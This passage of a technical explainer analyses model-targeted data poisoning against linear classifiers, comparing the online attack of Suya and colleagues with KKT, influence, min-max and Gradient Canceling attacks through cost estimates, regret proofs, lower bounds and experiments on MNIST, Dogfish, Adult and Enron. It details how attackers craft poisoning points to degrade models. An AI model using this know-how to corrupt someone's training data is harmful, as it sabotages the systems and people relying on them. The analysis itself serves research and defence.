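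An attacker can also retrain fully but start from the previous parameters, which is called a warm start. Adding one image to the 13,007 clean training images in MNIST 1–7 increases the training data by less than 0.01% and normally changes the solution very little. A warm start leads to the same parameters as training from scratch if the model is convex and has a unique solution, but it may not for a neural network, so the attacker might choose points against a different model from the one the operator trains.

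Suya and colleagues tested another shortcut, adding two copies of each point before retraining. On MNIST 1–7, this cut the running time roughly in half, because the attacker needs half as many rounds to add the same number of points. The attack's success rate fell by at most 0.7%, perhaps because consecutive searches on this dataset often return similar points. The main experiments still used single copies to make the results easier to interpret. Suya and colleagues do not report how many copies an attacker could add before the attack weakens noticeably.

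### No preset number of points

Steps 1 to 3 don't use the total number of points, so the attacker can run the algorithm until the model is bad enough. Suya and colleagues didn't know how many points to give the KKT attack for a particular target, so they ran their own attack until it reached the threshold and used the resulting number. They tested the KKT attack at only five sizes, from 20% to 100% of that number, because testing many more would have been infeasible. A single run of their own attack produced a result for every size.

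The algorithm returns the points in order of priority, so the first 500 points of a run of 2,000 are the same points it would have returned if the attacker had stopped at 500. An attacker whose budget is smaller than expected can use the beginning of the list without any new computation.

A list cut short is not necessarily a good attack for its size, though. When Suya and colleagues aimed for 15% error on MNIST 1–7, the full list of 6,192 points reduced the SVM's accuracy from 98.9% to 85.9%, but the first 2,477 points reduced it only to 98.1%. When they aimed for 10% error, the first 2,183 points reduced accuracy to 92.1%. An attacker with about 2,000 points would therefore have done better with the 10% target. The algorithm does not require the attacker to fix the number of points in advance, but choosing a sensible target still requires a rough idea of how many they can add.

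### A worked example

A very simple learner shows how well the sequential method can work and where it falls short. Suppose the model is a single number θ, trained to minimise the squared loss ½(θ − x)² over the data, so θ is the average of all examples. There are 10 clean examples with an average of 0, and the attacker may add any values between −1 and 1.

If the current average is θ and the target is θ_p, the loss difference on an example x is

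$$\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2-\tfrac12(\theta_p-x)^2=\tfrac12(\theta^2-\theta_p^2)+x\,(\theta_p-\theta)$$

This is linear in x, so the maximum is always at one end of the allowed range. The attacker adds 1 if the average is below the target and −1 if it is above. After the attacker adds k ones, the average is k/(10 + k).

For a target of 0.5, the attack adds a point with value 1 ten times, which brings the average to 10/20 = 0.5. No attack could use fewer points, because no other value between −1 and 1 raises the average as fast. If the attack added two copies per round, it would add the same ten points in five rounds.

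For a target of 0.45, the average is 8/18 ≈ 0.444 after eight points and 9/19 ≈ 0.474 after nine. The attack has overshot, so its tenth point is −1, which brings the average down to 0.4. It then continues to move back and forth around the target:

| Points added | Last point | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.474 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.400 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.429 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.455 |
| 13 | −1 | 0.391 |

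The online attack happens to reach exactly 0.45 with its 30th point, after adding 24 points at 1 and six at −1. An attacker who chooses the points jointly can reach 0.45 with nine, using eight at 1 and one at 0.55, since 8.55/19 = 0.45. The online attack therefore needs more than three times as many points for an exact match, but in practice the attacker may not care about one. With a stopping threshold of 0.01 for the loss difference, the online attack would have stopped after eight points, one fewer than the joint attack.

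The attack overshoots because the search treats the current model as fixed, so the loss difference leaves out how the new point will change the model. The same simplification makes the search easy. After eight ones, an attacker who works out how the ninth point will change the average would choose 0.55 and hit the target, so choosing the points in sequence does not itself cause the overshoot. With thousands of clean examples, each point moves the model much less and the overshoot is correspondingly small.

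### Comparing the total computation

We can estimate the total crafting cost of both kinds of attack with two simple formulas:

- Offline attack with bilevel gradients: budgets tried × update steps × (retraining + inverse-Hessian product)
- Online attack: points × (retraining + search)

As an illustration, suppose each retraining and each inverse-Hessian product takes 1 unit of computation, each search takes 0.1 units, and the offline attack needs 200 update steps.

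| Attack | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, one known budget | 1 × 200 × 2 | 400 |
| Offline, five budgets | 5 × 200 × 2 | 2,000 |
| Online, 1,000 points | 1,000 × 1.1 | 1,100 |
| Online, 10,000 points | 10,000 × 1.1 | 11,000 |

If the attacker knows the budget, the online attack takes less computation only up to 363 points. If the attacker has to try five budgets, that limit rises to 1,818 points. To find the smallest sufficient number of points up to 1,000 by binary search, the offline attacker needs about ten runs, or 4,000 units, while the online attack needs at most 1,100 units.

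Suya and colleagues ran attacks with numbers of poisoning points on both sides of these limits. Their attacks on SVMs used 32 to 169 points on Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish images with 1,800 training examples, and 1,737 to 6,192 points on MNIST 1–7. At 1.1 units per point, the largest Dogfish attack would take about 186 units and the largest MNIST 1–7 attack about 6,800.

If warm starts reduce each retraining to 0.1 units, the online attack with 10,000 points takes 2,000 units instead of 11,000. The offline attacker can use warm starts too, but still has to compute the inverse-Hessian product, so the total for one known budget only falls from 400 units to 220.

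Dataset size also matters. Suppose the clean set doubles and the budget stays at the same percentage. The online attacker then needs twice as many points, and each full retraining takes about twice as long, so the retraining takes about four times as much computation overall. The offline attack still needs about 200 updates, and its total computation roughly doubles. The online attack is therefore least attractive for large models trained on large datasets, at least when the attacker fully retrains after every point.

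Neither formula includes the computation needed to find a target model. Suya and colleagues find one with the label-flipping method of Koh and colleagues. The formulas also leave out offline attacks that don't use bilevel gradients.

### Sequential choice or no differentiation

The algorithm of Suya and colleagues both chooses points in sequence and avoids differentiating through training, and these other offline attacks help to separate the two properties. If the reduction in computation came from choosing points in sequence, an attack that optimises all its points jointly should not be able to achieve it.

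For linear classifiers, the KKT attack only has to solve a set of small convex problems for a fixed target. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) extends the use of a fixed target to other losses and to neural networks. In its Gradient Canceling attack, the attacker fixes the target parameters, computes the gradient of the clean data there, and adjusts all the poisoning points together until their gradients cancel the clean gradient. Each adjustment takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Because the parameters stay at the target throughout, the attacker doesn't retrain any model while crafting the points.

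Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling for 1,000 rounds in every experiment. As they state the algorithm, each round needs to process only the poisoned examples. With a budget of 3%, 1,000 rounds cover as many examples as 30 passes over the clean data, which is fewer than many networks need for one training run. They call the attack of Suya and colleagues "rather costly" by comparison, because it retrains the model in every round.

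In an appendix, Lu and colleagues also outline a version of their attack that finds one point at a time. It searches for the example whose gradient best counteracts what remains of the clean gradient, and shifts some weight from the earlier points to the new one. This version doesn't retrain the model either. But it requires a fixed budget and is not strictly an online attack, because it keeps changing the weights of earlier points. Lu and colleagues preferred the joint version, partly because an attacker would still have to convert the weighted points into an actual dataset.

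The table sorts the attacks by both properties. The bottom left cell contains the point-by-point method that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe for solving the bilevel problem.

| | Differentiates through training | Does not differentiate through training |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint** | Influence attack of Koh and colleagues | KKT attack of Koh and colleagues; Gradient Canceling by Lu and colleagues |
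| **Sequential** | Bilevel attack solved point by point | Min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues; model-targeted attack of Suya and colleagues |

The attacks on the right avoid the inverse Hessian whether they are joint or sequential, so choosing points one at a time can't be the reason. Three of the four avoid it because the attacker fixes a target model beforehand, and the min-max attack avoids it by giving the attacker and the operator the same objective. Fixing a target shifts some of the difficulty to choosing that target. Lu and colleagues get most of their targets by changing a trained network's parameters directly to make it less accurate, and a target may need far more poisoning points than the attacker has.

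Choosing one point at a time lets the attacker stop as soon as the model is bad enough, because the algorithm of Suya and colleagues retrains the model after every point. With Gradient Canceling, the attacker has to decide how many points to use, craft them all, and then train a model to find out whether they work. If the attacker already knows the number of points and the target, retraining after every point mostly wastes computation, and a joint attack that doesn't differentiate through training should be faster.

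## Proofs about how many points an online attack needs

Suya and colleagues prove that, for many convex models, an attacker using their algorithm can get as close to the target as they like by adding enough points. This isn't obvious, because the attacker never plans ahead, and in the mean-estimation example the average kept moving back and forth around the target of 0.45. Suya and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of points that any attack, online or offline, needs to produce a given target model. The difference between this limit and the number of points the online attack used is the most the attacker could have wasted by choosing points one at a time.

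### Regret and follow-the-leader

The first proof uses online convex optimisation, which studies a game with many rounds. In round k, a learner chooses parameters θ⁽ᵏ⁾. An opponent then reveals a loss function f_k, and the learner's loss for that round is f_k(θ⁽ᵏ⁾). Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single choice in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}f_k(\theta^{(k)})-\min_{\theta}\sum_{k=1}^{T}f_k(\theta)$$

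If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice, even if the opponent picks every loss function to do as much harm as possible.

In follow-the-leader, a simple strategy for this game, the learner chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. When the losses are linear, the strategy's regret can grow in proportion to T, as *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes. For example, suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the losses are ½θ, −θ, θ, −θ and so on. After the first round, −1 has the lowest total loss, so the learner chooses it and loses 1. Then 1 has the lowest total loss, so the learner switches and loses 1 again. This continues every round, while a learner who always chose 0 would lose nothing.

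The strategy works much better if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) gives a short proof in two steps. First, imagine a learner who can look one round ahead and already use the next leader. This learner has no regret, so the regret of follow-the-leader comes only from using each new leader one round late. Second, strong convexity limits how far the leader can move in round k to an amount proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like log T, and so does the regret. If μ is the minimum curvature of the losses and G their maximum steepness, the regret is at most

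$$\frac{2G^2}{\mu}\,(1+\ln T)$$

Estimating a mean satisfies this condition, and Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses almost the same problem as an example of logarithmic regret.

### Poisoning as a game

Suya and colleagues treat the attacker's simulated victim as the learner and the attacker as the opponent. The regret in their proof is therefore the victim's. (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard analyse a different regret in their work on data streams, namely what the attacker loses by not knowing the future data.)

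Let n be the number of clean examples, L_c(θ) the total loss of a model on them, and C the weight of the regulariser R. As before, θ_k is the model trained on the clean data and the first k poisoning points, so θ_0 is the clean model θ_c. The loss-based distance from a model θ to the target θ_p is the largest loss difference on any possible example:

$$d(\theta,\theta_p)=\max_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]$$

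The proof then has five steps.

1. **Clean data as the opening round.** The loss function in round 0 is f₀(θ) = L_c(θ) + nC·R(θ). Its minimum is the clean model.
2. **One poisoning point per round.** In round k, the attacker looks at the current model θ_{k−1}, finds the example (x_k, y_k) with the largest loss difference, and plays f_k(θ) = ℓ(θ; x_k, y_k) + C·R(θ).
3. **The leader is the trained model.** After k rounds, the sum of the loss functions is the total loss on the clean data and k poisoning points, plus (n + k)C·R(θ). Dividing by n + k gives exactly the objective that the operator minimises in training. Retraining after each point is therefore the same as playing follow-the-leader.
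4. **Comparison with the target.** Let α(T) be an upper limit on the regret after T points. No fixed choice does better than the best one in hindsight, so the learner's total loss exceeds the target's by at most α(T). In round k, the excess is d(θ_{k−1}, θ_p) plus C[R(θ_{k−1}) − R(θ_p)], because the attacker chose the example with the largest loss difference. In round 0, the clean model does better than the target, by f₀(θ_p) − f₀(θ_c).
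5. **Averaging.** If the excess in each round is at least γ times the distance, for some constant γ > 0, then adding up all rounds gives

$$\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{T}d(\theta_{k-1},\theta_p)\ \le\ \alpha(T)+f_0(\theta_p)-f_0(\theta_c)$$

The right-hand side contains a fixed number and a regret that grows slowly. The attacker can't keep finding examples with a large loss difference, because the sum of the differences would exceed the right-hand side. Dividing by Tγ gives a limit on the models' average distance from the target, and at least one model must be at least as close as that average.

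The constant γ in step 5 deals with the regulariser. A target with larger parameters than the current model pays a higher penalty in every round, which offsets part of the loss difference. In the published version of the theorem, Suya and colleagues therefore assume that some training set would produce the target even if the operator regularised slightly more strongly, with weight C(1 + δ) instead of C. On that training set, no other model can beat the target, so

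$$d(\theta,\theta_p)\ \ge\ C(1+\delta)\,\big[R(\theta_p)-R(\theta)\big]$$

The penalty can therefore cancel at most a fraction 1/(1 + δ) of the loss difference, and γ = δ/(1 + δ) is small enough for step 5. With δ = 0.1, γ is about 0.09, which makes the limit on the distance eleven times larger than it would be without a regulariser. An earlier version of the proof assumed only that some training set produces the target with weight C, an assumption that doesn't rule out γ = 0.

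### How fast the distance shrinks

Theorem 1 of Suya and colleagues states that after at most T steps, the attack produces a model whose distance from the target is no more than

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\alpha(T)+L_c(\theta_p)-L_c(\theta_c)}{T\,\gamma}$$

The numerator contains the regret and the amount by which the target's loss on the clean data exceeds the clean model's, and the denominator contains the number of poisoning points and the constant γ. A target is therefore easier to reach if it fits the clean data nearly as well as the clean model does.

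The theorem's formula leaves out the term nC[R(θ_p) − R(θ_c)], which appears in the proof. If the target has a larger penalty than the clean model, the true limit is somewhat higher. The term doesn't depend on T, so it doesn't change how fast the limit falls.

The guarantee also applies to the best model reached during the attack, which may not be the last one. For the target of 0.45 in the mean-estimation example, the distance is 0.003 after eight points but 0.029 after ten. This matters little to the attacker, who can record the distance in every round and discard the points that were added after the best model.

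Suya and colleagues show that α(T) grows like log T if the loss is convex with limited steepness and the regulariser is strongly convex, as with an SVM and the usual penalty ½‖θ‖², or if the loss is strongly convex and the regulariser is convex. In both cases, the distance falls at least as fast as log T / T. They warn that without strong convexity, the parameters can change drastically between rounds and the attack may not converge. With the penalty ½‖θ‖², the minimum curvature is C, so making C ten times smaller makes the regret bound ten times larger.

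For the regret, they use a result from McMahan's *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014). If we scale the curvature to 1, the regret of follow-the-leader is at most ½G²(1 + log T). The attack starts with n clean examples already in the training data, which makes the model harder to move, so their proof gives an even lower limit:

$$\alpha(T)=\frac{G^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n+k}\ \approx\ \frac{G^2}{2}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)$$

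With 13,007 clean images in MNIST 1–7 and 1,737 poisoning points, this is about 0.06G², compared with 4.2G² from the general formula. Unless G is very large, the target's excess loss on the clean data then matters more than the regret, and the attacker needs roughly twice as many points to halve the guaranteed distance.

The guarantee can require far more points than a particular attack needs. In the mean-estimation example with a target of 0.5, there is no regulariser, so γ = 1, and the target's excess loss on the ten clean examples is 10 × ½ × 0.5² = 1.25. Even with zero regret, the theorem guarantees a distance of 0.01 only after 125 points, whereas the attack reaches the target exactly with ten. The theorem limits the average distance over the whole run, including the early rounds when the model is still far from the target.

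### The square root in the abstract

The abstract of the earlier version instead describes the distance to the target as inversely proportional to the square root of T, the number of poisoning points. With 10,000 points, 1/√T is 0.01, while log T / T is about 0.0009.

The abstract might refer to the distance between the parameters of the two models, while the theorem refers to their losses. Strong convexity often relates a gap in loss to the square of a distance between parameters, which would explain a square root. But Appendix B of the same version rules this out for hinge loss. If the absolute values of each model's parameters add up to at most r, a loss-based distance of ε implies

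$$\|\theta-\theta_p\|_1\ \le\ r\,\varepsilon$$

To prove this, Suya and colleagues construct a single example with the label −1. Each of its features is +1/r or −1/r, depending on whether θ or θ_p has the larger parameter there, with the signs chosen so that θ has the higher loss. The features are small enough to keep both models' hinge losses out of the flat part, so the loss difference on this example is exactly ‖θ − θ_p‖₁/r, which can't exceed ε. Because this relation is linear, the distance between parameters for an SVM also falls at least as fast as log T / T.

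A more likely explanation is in Appendix A, where Suya and colleagues require only regret of order √T to show that the attack converges. Dividing √T by T gives 1/√T, the rate in the earlier abstract. They then prove the stronger logarithmic bound. The published abstract no longer mentions a square root, and the conference slides give log T / T.

### A lower bound for every attack that adds data

Theorem 1 shows that an attacker can approach a target with enough points, but an attack with a different method might need far fewer. Theorem 2 gives a number of points below which no attack can reproduce the target exactly by adding data. For any rival model θ, this number is at least

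$$z(\theta)=\frac{L_c(\theta_p)-L_c(\theta)+nC\,[R(\theta_p)-R(\theta)]}{d(\theta,\theta_p)+C\,[R(\theta)-R(\theta_p)]}$$

The numerator is the rival's lead over the target on the clean data, including the regulariser. The denominator is the most that a single poisoning point can reduce this lead. If the attacker uses fewer than z(θ) points, the rival still has a lower total than the target, so training will not return the target. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, so the attacker needs at least as many points as the highest of these bounds.

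For the mean-estimation example with a target of 0.5, a rival θ below the target leads by 5(0.25 − θ²), and one point can reduce the lead by at most ½(0.5 − θ)(1.5 − θ). Dividing the two gives

$$z(\theta)=\frac{10\,(0.5+\theta)}{1.5-\theta}$$

The attacker can calculate this bound for the models that come up during the attack:

| Points added so far | Average θ | z(θ) | Points any attack needs |
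|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.474 | 9.5 | 10 |

The clean model alone gives a weak bound because a single point can reduce its lead a lot. Models closer to the target have a smaller lead, but each point reduces it by less. As θ approaches 0.5, the bound approaches 10, the number of points the attack used.

With a target of 0.45, the bound approaches 8.2, so an exact match takes at least nine points. The joint attack from the earlier example reached this minimum. The online attack came within 0.003 of the target after eight points, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only exact matches.

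A corollary by Suya and colleagues extends the bound to approximate matches, but the extended bound becomes weak for large datasets. It subtracts nkε from the numerator, where k measures how much the distance can grow when the two models swap roles. For the 5% error target on MNIST 1–7, the total clean loss is about 2,255, and nε is about 1,300 at their threshold of ε = 0.1. If k is 2 or more, the numerator is negative and the bound is useless.

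The bound also depends on whether feature values are limited. If the attacker could add any value in the mean-estimation example, adding a single point of 5.5 to the ten clean examples would raise the average from 0 to 0.5. The loss difference would then have no maximum, so the bound would be zero, which Suya and colleagues interpret as a sign of a very powerful attacker.

Theorem 2 applies equally to online and offline attacks, so it can't show that online attacks need fewer points. An online attack can use fewer points only if the offline attack fails to find the best set, because an offline attacker could always choose the same points as an online one. The bound is useful for checking how close an online attack comes to the best possible one.

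### Points used on real data

Suya and colleagues calculated lower bounds for their attacks on SVMs. They used the model the attack had produced as a new target, ran the attack again towards it, and calculated z(θ) for every intermediate model. This avoids the problem with approximate matches, because the original poisoning points reproduce the new target exactly.

The experiments used MNIST 1–7, Dogfish and the Adult dataset, where the model predicts whether a person has a high or low income. The target models for Adult misclassify every low-income person in one cluster of similar people. The target models for the other two datasets have a given error rate across all test images.

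| Dataset and target | Points used | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, cluster 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 1.12 |
| Adult, cluster 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 1.15 |
| Adult, cluster 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 1.16 |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 1.99 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 1.42 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 1.26 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 15 | 2.13 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 45 | 1.98 |
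| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 83 | 2.04 |

On Adult, no other attack could have produced the same model with much less than 90% of the points the online attack used. An attacker therefore loses little by choosing the points in sequence for these targets. The results for Dogfish and the 5% target on MNIST 1–7 are less clear, since another attack might need only half as many points.

Suya and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps may arise because the attack is inefficient or because the calculated bound is too low. In their appendix they lean towards the first explanation, because the bound peaks in the middle of the attack and running the attack for longer wouldn't raise it. This is not very strong evidence, since the intermediate models all lie on the path of a single attack, and a rival elsewhere could give a higher bound. For convex losses, the highest bound over all rivals should match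 the smallest possible number of points, apart from rounding. This is because, as rivals approach the target from every direction, their bounds together amount to the condition that the gradients at the target cancel, which is also enough for training to return the target. A large gap may therefore just mean that the attack didn't pass any of the rivals that give the highest bounds.

Suya and colleagues repeated the calculation for models produced by the KKT attack on MNIST 1–7, using the same numbers of points as the online attack. The bounds were 856, 4,058 and 5,031, so the ratios were 2.03, 1.34 and 1.23. These are close to the online attack's ratios, and slightly lower for the two more ambitious targets. The gap is therefore not specific to attacks that choose points one at a time.

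### What the proofs leave open

Theorem 1 doesn't cover neural networks. The proof requires the simulated training to find the global minimum in every round, and the regret limit requires strongly convex losses. Theorem 2 doesn't assume convexity but assumes that the operator's training finds the global minimum, which an operator can't generally ensure for a neural network.

For logistic regression, the model meets the conditions of Theorem 1, but the attacker may not find the example with the largest loss difference. Suya and colleagues note that a similar guarantee holds if the search always finds an example with at least a fixed fraction of the maximum loss difference. If that fraction is half, the limit on the distance would roughly double. But they don't show that their search achieves any particular fraction, and they report no lower bounds for logistic regression because these require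 the exact maximum.

The target must also be attainable. No data between −1 and 1 has an average of 1.2, so an attacker with that target would add ones forever and the average would approach 1. In an SVM, the regulariser also limits the parameters. A model with all parameters at zero has a hinge loss of 1 on every example, so training never returns a model with C·R(θ) greater than 1. Even an attainable target may be impossible to reach exactly once the clean data is included. A dataset of only ones has an average of 1, but adding ones to the ten clean examples brings the average closer to 1 without ever reaching it.

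Neither theorem helps the attacker find a good target, although the choice of target can affect the number of points more than the attack's inefficiency does. In a separate experiment on MNIST 1–7, Suya and colleagues compared two targets with test errors of about 15%. The first had a total clean loss of 5,428, and the attack needed 6,762 points to get within 0.1 of it. The second, generated with an improved method, had a total clean loss of 4,642 and needed 3,206 points. The direction of the change agrees with Theorem 1, but a 14% reduction in clean loss cut the number of points by 53%, so the theorem is little use for predicting the size of the reduction in points.

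The proofs don't limit the computation needed to craft the points either. T is the number of poisoning points and therefore of rounds of retraining and searching, but the theorems don't cover how long each round takes or how long an offline attack would need for the same target. Suya and colleagues did not focus on computation, reasoning that an attacker can prepare the points in advance. They describe both their attack and the KKT attack as very efficient, and an ordinary laptop was enough for all their experiments.

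## Experiments on linear classifiers

The lower bounds show how far an attack is from the smallest possible number of points, but not whether an online attack does better than existing offline ones. Testing that requires running both on the same data with the same number of points. Suya and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind, testing their online attack against the offline KKT attack on two types of linear classifier, SVMs and logistic regression.

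### The online attack and the KKT attack

The comparison used the same three datasets as the lower bounds. Adult has 15,682 training examples with 57 features each, and each Dogfish image is represented by 2,048 numbers from a pretrained neural network. On Adult, Suya and colleagues sorted people into 20 clusters and picked three in which the clean model classified every low-income person correctly. The attacker wants the model to classify all of these low-income people as high-income. On the other two datasets, the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy.

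Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same target models and the same numbers of poisoning points, taking those numbers from the online attack. They report results for the KKT attack at only five budgets because each budget requires a complete rerun.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, after each attack had used all its points. For Adult, this is the accuracy on the chosen cluster. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

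| Dataset and target | SVM: points | KKT | Online | Logistic: points | KKT | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, cluster 0 | 1,866 | 15.4 | 0.5 | 2,005 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Adult, cluster 1 | 2,097 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 1,630 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| Adult, cluster 2 | 2,163 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 2,428 | 60.2 | 0.6 |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 756 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 2,113 | 96.4 | 90.4 |
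| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 82.7 | 85.9 | 3,907 | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 62 | 98.8 | 89.0 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 120 | 99.5 | 80.7 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 181 | 99.5 | 72.5 |

### Why the KKT attack fails on logistic regression

On logistic regression, the online attack did more damage than the KKT attack for all nine targets. The gap was largest on cluster 1 of Adult, where the online attack reduced accuracy to 0.5% and the KKT attack only to 95.8%. On Dogfish, the KKT attack left the classifier slightly more accurate than the clean model, which scored 98.5%.

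Suya and colleagues attribute this to the KKT attack's optimisation problem, which is highly non-convex for logistic loss and much harder to solve than the online attack's search problem.

The online attack probably also recovers better from a bad search. Each search adds only one point, and the attacker retrains the model before the next search, which can make up for a poor point. If the KKT optimiser stops at a poor solution, however, the attacker adds hundreds or thousands of copies of the same two poor points.

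This practical advantage reflects the limits of the KKT attack more than those of offline attacks in general. An offline attacker with a better optimiser for logistic loss might do just as well. The later Gradient Canceling attack of Lu and colleagues also optimises all its points together, but it does not depend on the hinge loss.

### Why the results on SVMs are closer

On SVMs, the two attacks produced models with accuracies within half a percentage point of each other for five of the six targets on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish. This is roughly what we should expect, because with the hinge loss, the KKT attack can find the global optimum for each split of its budget between the two classes. Both attacks also have the same target and roughly enough points to reach it, so their models are about as inaccurate as the target. For the 10% error target on MNIST 1–7, for example, the target model has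 an accuracy of 88.8%, and both attacks produced models with 90.2%.

The exception is the 15% error target, where the KKT attack did more damage. The target model has an accuracy of 83.3%. The online attack reduced accuracy only to 85.9%, while the KKT attack reduced it to 82.7%, below the target. An attacker who cares more about causing errors than matching the target model would prefer the KKT result, even though the online attack generally came closer to its targets.

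The KKT attack was much less reliable with smaller budgets. With 80% of the points for the same target (about 4,950), it left the SVM at 98.3% accuracy, barely below the clean model's 98.9%. The online attack lowered accuracy to 92.7% with the same number of points.

On Adult, the online attack seems to win clearly on SVMs too, but the results for smaller budgets change the picture. These are the accuracies on cluster 0:

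| Share of the 1,866 points | KKT | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| 40% | 65.4 | 51.6 |
| 60% | 14.9 | 35.6 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 15.4 | 0.5 |

The KKT attack was ahead at 60% and 80% of the points, but became weaker with more. An attacker who had run all five budgets could use the 80% result, which lowers accuracy to 1.1% with about 1,490 points. On cluster 1, the KKT attack lowered accuracy to 1.4% with 80% of the points. Most of the gap at the full budget therefore disappears for these two clusters if the offline attacker can use fewer points. The gap remains for cluster 2, where the KKT attack never lowered accuracy below 15.9%.

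Suya and colleagues suggest that the KKT attack fails because it tries to reproduce the target exactly with too few points. This may be true at small budgets, but it doesn't explain why the attack gets worse with more points. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that, under mild conditions, the best possible indiscriminate attack never gets weaker as its budget grows. The theorem concerns overall error rather than errors on one cluster, but the drop at 100% still suggests that the KKT attack missed a better set of points.

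### Sequential attacks that took days

Suya and colleagues also compared their attack with several that have no target model, using MNIST 1–7 and budgets of up to 30%, or about 3,900 points. At 30%, their attack lowered the SVM's accuracy to 84.3%. The original min-max attack left it at 92.9%, and two attacks based on bilevel gradients left it at about 97%.

The min-max attack also chooses its points one at a time, so sequential selection can't explain the 8.6-percentage-point difference. The target model is a more likely reason, especially since Suya and colleagues generated it with their improved method.

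Two of the gradient attacks, one by Biggio and colleagues for SVMs and one by Demontis and colleagues for logistic regression, also craft their points one at a time. Both were extremely slow on the full training set because each point required a lot of computation. Suya and colleagues sped them up by adding 10 copies of each crafted point for logistic regression and 100 for the SVM. With 100 copies, a 30% budget requires only about 39 different points, but the attack on the SVM still took three days. Crafting points one at a time therefore doesn't make an attack fast if the attacker computes a bilevel gradient for each one.

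An attacker can also copy training examples and flip their labels, which takes almost no computation. To reach 5% error on MNIST 1–7, this attack needed 6,510 points, while the online attack needed 1,737. Random label flipping did surprisingly well on Adult, where 1,268 points reduced the SVM's accuracy on cluster 1 to 2.8%, compared with 0% for the online attack.

Suya and colleagues think label flipping works well here because the people in a cluster resemble each other, so mislabelled examples affect the whole group. Most of Adult's features are also binary, which leaves little to optimise. An attacker who can easily add more points may therefore have no reason to use either of the more sophisticated attacks on such data.

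### Running times on the Enron data

Koh and colleagues measured how long their attacks took to raise an SVM's error on the Enron spam data to 17%, with a budget of 3%. They used an improved min-max attack that still chooses points one at a time but also has a target model.

| Attack | How it chooses points | Time to 17% error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Jointly | 286 minutes | 18.3% |
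| Min-max | One after another | 28 minutes | 23.7% |
| KKT | Jointly | 27 seconds | 22.5% |

The sequential attack was about ten times faster than the influence attack and about 60 times slower than the KKT attack, both of which are joint attacks. The KKT and influence attacks each ran on two cores of an Intel Xeon E5 processor, and the influence attack also used a GeForce GTX Titan X graphics card. Even without the card, the KKT attack was over 600 times faster than the influence attack. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the KKT attack avoiding the inverse Hessian and solving convex problems.

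The gap between the KKT and min-max attacks is harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues don't specify the hardware for the min-max attack. That attack took 28 minutes to complete its run for the first target, which already produced an error of 23.0%. The KKT attack's 27 seconds cover only the targets it had processed when the error passed 17%.

Still, it makes sense that the min-max attack is slower here, because it has to search for a new example at every step, and the attacker throws away the examples from the warm-up steps. The KKT attack only has to find two points for each split of the budget.

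This advantage disappears when there are many classes. An attack on an SVM with ten classes can require 90 distinct points, and the KKT attacker would have to try different ways of dividing the budget among them. The min-max attack avoids this because it picks the best label in each search, so choosing points one at a time saves computation here even though the model is linear. Koh and colleagues used the min-max attack on the full MNIST dataset, with all ten digits, and raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% with a 3% budget.

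### Four attacks with the same budget

In a 2023 study, Suya and colleagues benchmarked four attacks: the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, and the online attack from their earlier paper. They gave each attack a budget of 3% and ran it on SVMs and logistic regression without defences. The datasets were Adult, Dogfish, three pairs of MNIST digits, and two versions of Enron.

The four attacks usually did similar damage to the same dataset, but the damage varied much more between datasets. The best attack on an SVM raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST 1–7, 7.9 on Dogfish and 31.9 on Enron.

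Suya and colleagues show that attacks tend to do less damage when the two classes are far apart relative to their spread and the attacker has little room to place extreme points. When they let the poisoned MNIST images have pixel values of up to 10 instead of 1, poisoning raised the error by 15.6 points, up from 2.4.

If four attacks do about the same damage with the same budget, none of them needs far fewer poisoning points than the others. The comparison then depends on computation and on what the attacker has to know in advance. For datasets of this size, computation may not matter much. Suya and colleagues say that the attacks can run on a laptop, except for the influence attack, which a GPU can speed up. A difference between seconds and minutes is unlikely to stop an attacker who only has to craft the points once.

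Suya and colleagues found the attacks too slow to run on the larger IMDB dataset of film reviews, so they used the error that Koh and colleagues had published.

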